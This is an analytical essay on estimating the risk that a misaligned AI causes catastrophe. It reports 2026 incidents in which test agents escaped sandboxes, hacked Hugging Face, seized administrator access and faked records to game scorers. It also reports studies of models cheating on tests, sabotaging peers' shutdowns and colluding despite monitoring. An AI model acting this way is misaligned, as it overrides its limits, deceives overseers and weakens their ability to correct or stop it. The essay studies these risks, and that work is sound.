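An estimator can begin by choosing the period that r covers and asking how likely AI is to become self-sufficient before it ends. The end of the period matters more than the date of deployment, because a system could wait until it no longer needed people. Call this chance s. For each end state, the estimator then needs the chance that it happens if AI does become self-sufficient (a) and the chance if it does not (b). The estimate of r for that end state is

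r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The chance b should not be zero even for extinction, because of slow harms such as heating the planet and because a system might misjudge its own readiness. With invented values of 20% for a and 1% for b for extinction, and 40% and 25% for disempowerment, the results are:

| Chance that AI becomes self-sufficient in the period (s) | r for extinction | r for disempowerment |
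|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 32.5% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 38.5% |

For a system deployed in 2026 and a period of twenty years, Lee's forecast implies that s is below 10%. Cotra's implies that it is above 50%, since she gives better than even odds to the first ten years alone. If they both accepted the invented values, their estimates of extinction would differ by a factor of at least 3.6, but their estimates of disempowerment could differ by a factor of only 1.2. The argument about robots therefore matters much more for estimating extinction than for estimating disempowerment.

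Both forecasts are for the world in general, but r is conditional on a capable misaligned system already running. Such a system could speed up the automation that would let it operate without people, so s should probably be somewhat higher than either forecast suggests.

The calculation needs repeating for each year of deployment, because s rises as companies automate physical work. The values of a and b may change too, since people could come to depend on the AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a fully automated economy whose AI suddenly stops working. People could not operate or maintain the robot factories, and might fall back to primitive technology amid violent conflict. Switching the AI off would then be dangerous, so authorities would be less likely to do it.

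Cotra and Lee broadly agree that the things to watch are how many humanoid robots companies make, how good the robots' hands are, and what the robots cost to buy and repair. Cotra would also track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. She thinks the danger grows well before that number includes everyone. If AI needed only a few thousand workers, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep it running.

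## Judging whether people would notice and respond in time

While a misaligned system depends on machines that people run, people can stop it by cutting off its power, its access or its money. But somebody has to notice the problem and act before the system is too well established to remove. An estimator can divide the human response into five steps and ask how long each would take:

- Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
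- Attribution: people work out that an AI system is responsible, and which one.
- Decision: somebody with the authority to stop the system chooses to do so.
- Action: people carry out the decision.
- Recovery: people remove whatever the system left behind, repair the damage and fix the cause.

People respond in time if, after the system's first unauthorised act, they stop it before it reaches a position from which nobody can remove it. Stopping it may take less time than all the steps of a response added together, because a victim can sometimes block an attack without knowing who is behind it.

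A given T may be short for a slow system and far too long for a fast one. If the system's foothold (the machines, accounts and money it controls) doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before people stop it. The growth rates in this table are invented, but the delays are close to real ones from 2026:

| Time until people stop the system (T) | Growth if the foothold doubles every week | Growth if it doubles every day |
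|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 days | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 12 days | 3.3 times | about 4,100 times |
| 12 weeks | about 4,100 times | limited only by how much there is to take |

### The July break-in, step by step

In the best-documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with computer tools) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

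Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out a server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, repaired it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came into service, agents were on the internet again.

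Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or what it meant. It was therefore not enough for someone in the company to notice. Anyone estimating the risk should ask whether the person most likely to notice a problem could order a stop or quickly reach someone who could.

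The agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. Over the weekend they ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted monitoring system with spotting the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

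Identifying the attacker took longer. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was running it. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

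On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. It realized that its own models were behind the breach only on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and the two companies compared what they knew. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

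Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who the attacker was, but it could not stop the agents, which were still running at OpenAI. On 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. That would be a quick response by most companies' standards, but in those five and a half hours agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

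Recovery was the least reliable step. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 places where agents had exchanged messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use. One of the models involved on 19 July had regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. One overlooked copy could undo the response if a system were trying to survive.

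### Other incidents and their delays

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems, three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The table sets these cases beside the different parts of the OpenAI incident:

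| Incident | Began | Who detected it, and when | Contained | Disclosed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of a server inside OpenAI | First forbidden messages 12 May; administrator control 26 June | OpenAI staff, about 26 May; monitoring alerts 27 June and 5 July | 5 July, but agents were back online by 8 July | August | Responders took the server offline |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 13 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access; many test runs had already ended |
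| Agents attack OpenAI's own infrastructure | 9 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 19 July | From 19 to 20 July | August | Responders stopped the test runs |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April | Anthropic's review, 23 to 24 July | 23 July, when it stopped all its hacking tests | 30 July | No person at the time; one model stopped by itself, and a software registry removed one malicious package |

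The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, and at least 12 weeks passed before anyone noticed. Once staff started looking, they found all three in two days. The records had been there all along, so the delay mostly reflects how long it took somebody to look, not how hard the incidents were to find. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

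The malicious package was public for about an hour before the registry's automatic security checks removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. No one could have responded fast enough to prevent this, although a person could have prevented the whole incident by checking the test environment beforehand.

Reporting to the authorities can add a long delay. An AI agent gained access to a US Medicare portal on 18 June. The company behind it learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. In test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, the barrier that held was a human software maintainer, who refused the malicious code.

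These are incidents that somebody eventually found. Any that remain undiscovered have longer delays, so averages taken from the table would be too optimistic.

### How far these incidents resemble a bid for power

OpenAI's agents sought power in the sense that they tried to gain access that humans did not mean to grant them. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their purpose was narrow, though. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

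A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing a goal of their own and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But two of its three models carried on after seeing signs that their targets were real. One decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, and the other convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The third and newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

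A system making a deliberate bid for power would probably be harder to detect than any of these. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and earlier agents had overloaded a server until it stopped working. Nothing suggests they were trying hard to avoid human attention. They did look for ways to alter the records of their work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained faked records of commands. All the fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more successful tampering, especially after the period it examined.

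A deceptive system could use the same techniques on investigators, who may also have to rely on AI to read the evidence. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The team noticed errors and overly charitable summaries in its work, and could not rule out that it had sometimes misled them. Attribution would be much harder if the system under investigation had altered the records and a copy of it was helping to analyse them.

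The incidents also look worse than ordinary use would be because the tests ran without the safeguards that companies put on released products. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround its public models, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also reports that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from checking for behaviour OpenAI already knew about, so they are better evidence that it would catch the same thing again than that it would catch something new. Assessing the safeguards was outside METR's remit.

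The delays in the table are therefore most useful as estimates for systems that are capable but not trying to hide. For a system that is trying to hide, an estimator should lengthen the detection step most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a system needs 60 days of quiet preparation and one day of open action to become impossible to remove. People who detect it only when it acts openly have a day to finish the other steps, while people who detect it halfway through the preparation have about a month. Improving detection here helps far more than shortening a decision from six hours to one.

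### Whether warning shots would lead to correction

A response can also come too late for one system but in time for the next. Carlsmith expects that if alignment is a real problem, weaker systems will show it first, in settings where people can still correct them. He sees these warning shots as important evidence and thinks earlier ones are better because they give researchers more time to understand them. But he gives several reasons not to rely on them.

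People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. A fix can remove the behaviour they saw without changing the aim behind it. In Carlsmith's example, developers penalise a system for lying, and it may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

More capable systems make fewer bids for power that are likely to fail, so visible failures could become rarer even if alignment has not improved. People might then conclude that they had solved the problem or that the earlier systems had just been stupid. Carlsmith adds that a system may learn to avoid getting caught soon after it learns why power is useful. The period of obvious misbehaviour could then be very short or absent, even if overall AI progress were gradual.

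Finally, some developers may see the warnings and continue anyway, because they think the risk is smaller than others do or because they want the profit. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

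But he also points to technologies that societies did hold back. Countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and fewer have acquired nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. People have also avoided human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. He expects serious AI incidents to lead to recalls, laws and bans that change the conditions under which companies build the next systems, a process he calls corrective feedback loops.

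The disagreement depends on which of these cases AI most resembles. Nobody stood to gain much from cloning people, and a country that wants nuclear weapons needs scarce materials and large facilities. AI is useful throughout the economy, as fossil fuels are, and several companies are competing to build the best systems, so the incentives look more like those behind climate change. However, AI incidents can do immediate harm that investigators can trace to a particular company, as happened in July. This difference, which Carlsmith himself notes, should make a corrective response easier than it has been for carbon emissions, where the harm is slow and everybody contributes to it.

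### How companies and governments responded in 2026

The OpenAI incident supports Carlsmith's first worry. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that responders knew about, but agents found others within two days. OpenAI plans to train models against the kinds of behaviour it observed, which could teach a model to misbehave less visibly. It also plans audits to look for forms of misalignment nobody has seen before, but these would help only if they caught behaviour the training had hidden.

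The evidence on his second worry is ambiguous. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped by itself. The company calls this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, while cautioning that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The model may have stopped because it had become better at recognising real consequences, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected people were watching would look much the same from outside. The model's visible reasoning supports the more hopeful explanation in this case, but six runs cannot settle the question for future models.

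The record is mixed on whether companies press on. Both companies reacted within days once they understood what had happened. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model mainly responsible for the July attack and of models derived from it. One company's disclosure also led another to find incidents it had missed, which is the kind of corrective feedback loop Carlsmith hopes for.

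The pauses did not last long. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 45 days after containing the July incident. Astra is from the same family as the model that regained administrator access on 19 July, though OpenAI trained it differently in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour. In late September, the Associated Press reported a second pause after further incidents. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

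The shelved release is the strongest evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready. But OpenAI alone made that decision and could reverse it. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

Legislation has moved more slowly. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost six months after the break-in. In the European Union, amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither timetable was a response to the July incident, so they are weak evidence of how lawmakers would respond to a worse one. They do show that ordinary lawmaking takes much longer than the few weeks between one incident and the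 next.

The events of 2026 should change an estimate of r only modestly, because one would expect short voluntary pauses both from cautious companies and from companies that mostly want to avoid bad publicity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an estimator thinks people are equally likely to respond well or badly to warning shots. If the events of 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if people will respond well and a 50% chance if they will respond badly, the probability that people respond well rises from 50% to about 62%. A pause that lasted a year while competitors went ahead would be much stronger evidence.

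Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment already assumes that earlier warnings failed, so lowering it because warning shots are likely would count them twice. Evidence that people respond well after a very large disaster would still be a reason to lower it.

### Whether governments could handle an emergency

Companies can stop systems that they run. If a system had copied itself elsewhere, or if the company in charge would not or could not act, governments would have to decide what to do. Research on emergency planning, including work at RAND, treats loss of control much like other disasters. Governments should settle in advance what counts as an incident, who has to report it and to whom, and who has the authority to order containment. Otherwise officials will spend the first hours settling these questions while the system becomes harder to contain.

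The events of July suggest that the authorities were unprepared. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the companies identified the source themselves. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law. He also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Working out who was responsible could therefore itself be dangerous. For a week nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a government that guessed wrongly might have blamed another country.

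Governments have some influence over companies that cooperate. According to a headline carried by PBS, Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive. This is a useful precedent for the decision step, but it involved one company and a model that the company still controlled. An order to one company would do little against copies running on computers in several countries, and physically shutting down data centres would cause harm of its own if hospitals, banks and power companies relied on them.

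Independent investigation is another weak point. OpenAI invited METR's staff in for six days, agreed the scope with them, could remove non-public information from their report, and did not give them access to the main model, which it had locked away. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it was conscious of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that it thinks these could take weeks or months. Their findings could still help improve the next model, but would come too late to help decide what to do about one that is still spreading.

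Some preparations would speed up the response no matter who was in charge. OpenAI plans to build tools that stop a test automatically if the staff on call do not answer an alert, tools that halt a given kind of test across the whole company, and clearer rules about who may pause a system. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and check in advance a capable AI model that they can run on their own computers. Governments could adopt both companies' ideas. Automatic stops help most when false alarms do little harm, as in a test run. If an AI system controls part of a power grid, a false alarm could itself do serious damage, so people will want a human to decide, which will slow the response in the cases where the stakes are highest.

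## Judging whether other AI systems would help or hinder

By the time a misaligned system is dangerous, other AI systems will probably be guarding networks, writing software and advising armies. They could help people stop it, and could react much faster than any official. They lower the chance of catastrophe if they do what people want, are capable enough to matter and are working against the right target, but raise it if they share the misaligned system's bad aims or help it.

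### The argument from a balance of power

Aschenbrenner (2021), reviewing Carlsmith's report in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into disempowerment at 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. His main reason was that a misaligned system would appear in a world already full of capable rivals. He sees human society as a collection of badly motivated agents that keep each other in check by competing. His examples are China, which also appears in the argument that Kokotajlo criticises, and Amazon, whose interests differ from the public's but which society still more or less steers towards useful ends.

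He expected the same to happen with AI. A misaligned system would probably need to take control of infrastructure and weapons by hacking, and he expected many specialised AI systems to be defending against hackers by then. He also thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another, even if alignment in general was hard. The United States and China would each build military AI to fight the other's, so a takeover would require both countries' systems to fail in the same way and then cooperate. As a last resort, a navy could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres.

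Aschenbrenner named two ways this could fail. A sudden jump in capability might leave one system far ahead of all the others. Or many systems might deceive people together, behaving well through testing and for years afterward while people gave them more and more control, including control of rival armies. He found the second scenario somewhat implausible, but called the question of whether AI systems would fail in a correlated way and deceive people together "fairly central".

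Levinstein, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. This balance is more useful to estimate than the number of capable systems, because more systems help only if enough of them do what people want. Considering the balance doesn't necessarily make someone an optimist, as Levinstein put the chance of disempowerment at 50%, above Carlsmith's 40%.

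### Which systems people could rely on

In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may hold each other in check, but thinks this protects people only if people and the tools they control can still compete. The best way to do that would be to build aligned APS systems that are a match for the misaligned ones. Without them, people would have to rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, better computer security, control of computing power and existing armies. Carlsmith thinks these would be a temporary fix at most, because the misaligned systems would keep improving. He suspects that most of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how much these advantages would help.

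Simpler tools might lose to APS systems because APS systems can plan and understand their strategic position. Carlsmith finds it very plausible, but not certain, that these abilities would give them an edge in science, strategy and persuasion. He says it would be a big source of comfort if they didn't. He agrees that defensive AI able to block hacking would help a great deal. But attackers might have the advantage in hacking, and a system can also gain power by trading with people or deceiving them.

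He is more doubtful about setting one misaligned system against another, because the defending system would also try to seize power in some situations. People would have to control its opportunities and incentives, which is almost as hard as aligning it. They would also be tempted to give it more resources and freedom to help it win, and if it won, they would face a stronger misaligned system.

Controlling computing power also has limits. Training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a finished system might be a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips. It could also buy or steal more, or trick people into providing them. A government would need to be confident that it had found the right data centre before attacking one, especially in another country.

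Carlsmith finds some comfort in a world of many AI systems. If none is yet overwhelmingly powerful, he expects complicated bargaining among people and misaligned systems rather than an AI bloc united against humanity.

### Whether developers would fail together

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different systems would all be misaligned in a similar way. Carlsmith answers that their alignment depends on an obvious common factor, whether anybody knows how to build an aligned APS system. If nobody does, everyone who builds an APS system will build a misaligned one.

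Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five leading developers has a 30% chance of producing a misaligned system. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If they can only fail together, for the same reason, it is 30%. The table adds a case in between, with a 15% chance of a shared problem that makes all five fail. Otherwise each fails independently about 18% of the time, which keeps each developer's overall chance at 30%. To calculate r, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if at least one of the five has an aligned system and 60% if none does.

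| How the failures are related | At least one fails, P(M) | All five fail | All five fail, given that at least one does | r | Total risk, P(M) × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 0.24% | 0.3% | 10% | 8% |
| Half of each developer's risk is shared | 68% | 15% | 22% | 21% | 14% |
| Entirely shared | 30% | 30% | 100% | 60% | 18% |

A shared cause makes a misaligned deployment less likely, because the failures happen together. But it also removes the aligned systems that would have helped, so r is six times higher and the total risk more than doubles. In the middle case, the shared problem accounts for almost all of the 15% chance that every developer fails. An estimator will therefore learn more about r by asking what the developers have in common than by refining the 30% estimate for each one.

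Some evidence suggests that AI systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They agreed more often if both were accurate, or if they shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. These results are weak evidence about whether developers would fail together at alignment, because wrong answers to test questions aren't misaligned aims. They are more relevant to defence, because an AI monitor might overlook the same things as the people or systems that checked the model before release.

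A more relevant comparison is *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), in which AI agents running seven models from six developers attempted coding tasks. Each task came with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so no honest solution could pass them all. The agents' instructions mentioned three earlier failed attempts and criticism from the team lead. The researchers counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code that returned the wrong answer for the one input the faulty test used.

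When no teammate tried to influence them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 78% of attempts, Kimi K3 in 83%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Models from five of the six developers therefore shared this fault. This pattern looks like the middle row of the table, although cheating on an impossible task is very different from trying to gain power.

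### How far apart the developers are

An aligned system from another developer can help only if it is not too far behind the misaligned one. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes that the leading company is two to nine months ahead. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, the leader's models could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long with a two-month lead and about 5.7 times as long with a nine-month lead. Task length doesn't directly measure how powerful a system is, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the gap in capability.

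Safety may also cost performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith gives the examples of a method that works only on weaker systems and one that needs expensive extra training and tight limits on use. A tax can be converted into months of delay. If safe methods cost a share c of a system's performance, and performance doubles every d months, the careful developer falls behind by

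d × log₂(1 / (1 − c)) months.

If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a safety method that halves that length sets its developer back 3.6 months. A careful developer with a two-month lead could give up about a third of its system's task length and stay level with its rivals, and one with a nine-month lead could give up about four-fifths. But if a careless developer has a two-month lead and the safety method halves the careful developer's task length, the misaligned system can do tasks nearly three times as long as the aligned one can.

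A smaller gap between developers leaves a misaligned system with more rivals of similar ability, which should lower r if some of them are aligned. However, it also means that more organisations can build dangerous systems, and Carlsmith points out that this makes it more likely that at least one will be reckless or overconfident. Close competition may also push careful developers to cut corners.

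Even a gap that looks small today could be decisive. Carlsmith considers it plausible that a developer, or a misaligned system, could turn a realistic lead into a decisive strategic advantage, because advanced AI might improve quickly in many areas that bring power. He admits that anyone who makes this argument has to explain why no person or country has taken over the world so far. Part of his answer is that technology would be much more powerful and change much faster than in the past.

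### Whether AI systems report or protect one another

Carlsmith distinguishes between many systems being misaligned, many systems deceiving people, and systems working together. He finds widespread misalignment very plausible and would expect it to lead to a lot of deception, but he doesn't assume that the systems would cooperate. AI systems do sometimes cooperate. About 700 agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although all of them were OpenAI's. Several experiments have tested what models do when another AI system misbehaves or is about to be shut down.

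Ozer and his colleagues put their agents in 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth teammate that the researchers controlled. In some teams, the fourth teammate wrote in the group chat that it had cheated and that "everyone does it". In others, it wrote that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. In the rest, it stayed silent. The agents later wrote a final report to the user, where they could mention the cheating.

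The two Claude models reported the cheating teammate in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other models in 0% to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol had nothing to report because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed and never read the message. Half of the teams had been told that a human auditor would review the chat, and their reporting rate was 31%, compared with 29% for the rest. Anyone using AI systems to watch each other should therefore choose watchers by how they behaved in tests like this one, because warning them about an audit may not help much. Only two agents, both Claude Opus, replied to the cheating teammate and urged it to own up.

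The teammate's message also changed how often the agents themselves cheated:

| What the fourth teammate did | All models | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Said it had cheated | 66.2% | 98.3% |
| Stayed silent | 62.9% | 78.3% |
| Said it had reported the problem honestly | 55.7% | 45.0% |

Good behaviour spread further than bad behaviour. DeepSeek changed most, because most of its agents hadn't yet decided what to do when the message arrived. The two Claude models never cheated, whatever the teammate said. A few honest systems might therefore improve the behaviour of undecided ones. But in a smaller set of 60 teams that mixed models from different developers, the honest message did not lower the rate of cheating. That part of the study was exploratory, so it is weak evidence either way.

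Models may also protect each other from people. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI system being shut down or deleted. In one task, a model had to score another system's work, and a low score would trigger a shutdown. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, and the other system's files were too old to qualify. All eight models sometimes gave false scores, changed the shutdown settings, pretended to comply while monitored or copied the other system to a different machine, though nobody had told them to protect it. Rates of this behaviour reached 99% in some cases and were higher when the two systems had cooperated well in the past.

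*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, mostly found the same pattern but not always the same rates. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original's by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The replication also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and the models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI system. This weakens the most alarming interpretation, that AI systems are loyal to each other and would side with each other against people. But a model that won't shut down another system is a poor defense against a misaligned one, whatever its reason. The Claude models sometimes refused these tasks openly, which is better than sabotage because people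 can see the refusal and assign the task to something else.

Some of this behaviour may depend on how researchers word their instructions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the instructions no longer stressed the importance of their goal. But Dawn Song, whose team ran the original peer-preservation experiments, said her instructions contained no such language.

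Monitoring may not deter models that are inclined to cooperate with each other. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes market experiments in which telling agents that someone was monitoring their behaviour or thoughts generally reduced collusion only slightly. Agents given a hint to collude did so more when told that someone was reading their thoughts, but their written reasoning looked no more suspicious.

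The alternative is to watch what the agents do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using separate AI overseers that gain nothing from the task. They would look for suspiciously stable prices or bids and for hidden signals in messages, and could slow the agents down or call in a person. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a broader version, in which some AI systems criticise, supervise and even rewrite others, and suggests that this might work even if no single system was safe on its own. Shared errors matter here as well, because oversight would work best if the overseers had different faults from the systems they watched.

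### Losing to many systems at once

People may lose power even if no AI system ever defeats the others. Carlsmith imagines a world of powerful, evenly matched systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. None of them takes over, because they are evenly matched, but people can no longer compete with any of them. He would expect people to be permanently disempowered. Anyone estimating the risk therefore has to ask whether people would stay competitive in a multipolar world (one with several comparable powers), as well as whether the misaligned systems would check each other.

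Paul Christiano has described two ways misaligned AI systems could cause a catastrophe. In one, AI systems become very good at achieving goals people can measure, such as higher profits or less reported crime, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want. In the other, systems that seek influence spread through the economy, and a shock such as a war sets off a chain of failures too fast for people to recover from.

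*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society's main systems without a hostile AI or a sudden advance. Ordinary competition would be enough, because it would give companies and governments reasons to keep handing tasks to AI. In Chin's version, AI becomes capable enough for widespread use and replaces people in their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford basic necessities. Chin expects people would have to deal with much of this risk downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met. AI systems that could fight off a hacker would be little help, because there would be no attack to stop.

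*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be wrong, because people who lost their jobs would still have votes for some time, and governments might restrict AI before the loss of power became permanent. But governments might hesitate, since a country that restricted AI could fall behind its rivals.

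Aschenbrenner thought people would fight hard against a badly misaligned AI, so an AI that did take over would probably have aims that were only slightly wrong. His example is a system that pursues economic growth sensibly but neglects opera. This is partly why he put the chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at only 50%. Carlsmith disagreed, because he thinks that in most cases people would have wanted to stop the takeover and been unable to.

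Gradual scenarios count towards r only if misaligned systems bring them about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody puts the chance of gradual disempowerment at 12% and thinks misaligned systems would be responsible in a third of those cases. The chance of gradual disempowerment caused by misaligned systems is then 4%. If the chance of M is 50%, these cases add 8 percentage points to r (4% divided by 50%), unless the estimate already includes them under takeover by a single system.

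## Combining the judgements in an event tree

An event tree combines judgements about a misaligned system's capabilities, its dependence on people, and the likely response of humans and other AI systems into one value of r. The tree starts from a single event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Each branch gets a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end.

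*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A reactor's event tree might start with a loss of coolant, then branch on whether each safety system works and whether the operators act correctly.

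### Building the tree

For AI, the tree starts at M, when a misaligned system begins running with real influence. C is permanent disempowerment within twenty years. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Branch | Chance, given the branches before it | Cases that end safely here | Cases that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes a serious bid for power | 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| People do not stop it early | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
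| Physical dependence does not hold it back | 0.5 | 15% | 15% |
| Other AI systems do not stop it | 0.6 | 6% | 9% |
| People do not reverse the loss | 0.7 | 2.7% | 6.3% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives an estimate of 0.063 for r. The table also shows how the other 94% of cases end. In 2.7% of cases people lose control and later regain it, so these inputs imply about three recoveries for every seven permanent losses. Anyone who finds that ratio implausible should change the last input.

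Each probability is conditional on every earlier branch having gone badly. The 0.6 for other AI systems is the chance that they fail to stop the misaligned system, given that people have already failed and it has the physical support it needs. Other AI systems might do better in ordinary conditions, so an estimator should not copy their general success rate into the tree without adjusting it, especially if one cause could defeat several defences.

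The capability margin has no branch of its own because it affects all five branches. It is simplest to decide which kind of system the tree describes before choosing any numbers. An estimator considering several kinds can build a tree for each and take the weighted average.

A fault tree can help with a single branch by working backwards from a failure to the smaller failures that could cause it. People fail to stop a system early if nobody detects it, if somebody detects it but nobody with authority decides to act, or if the action doesn't work. If detection, the decision and the action each have a 0.8 chance of succeeding, people stop the system early about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). That is close to the 0.5 in the table, even though each step looks fairly reliable.

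### Which input moves the answer most

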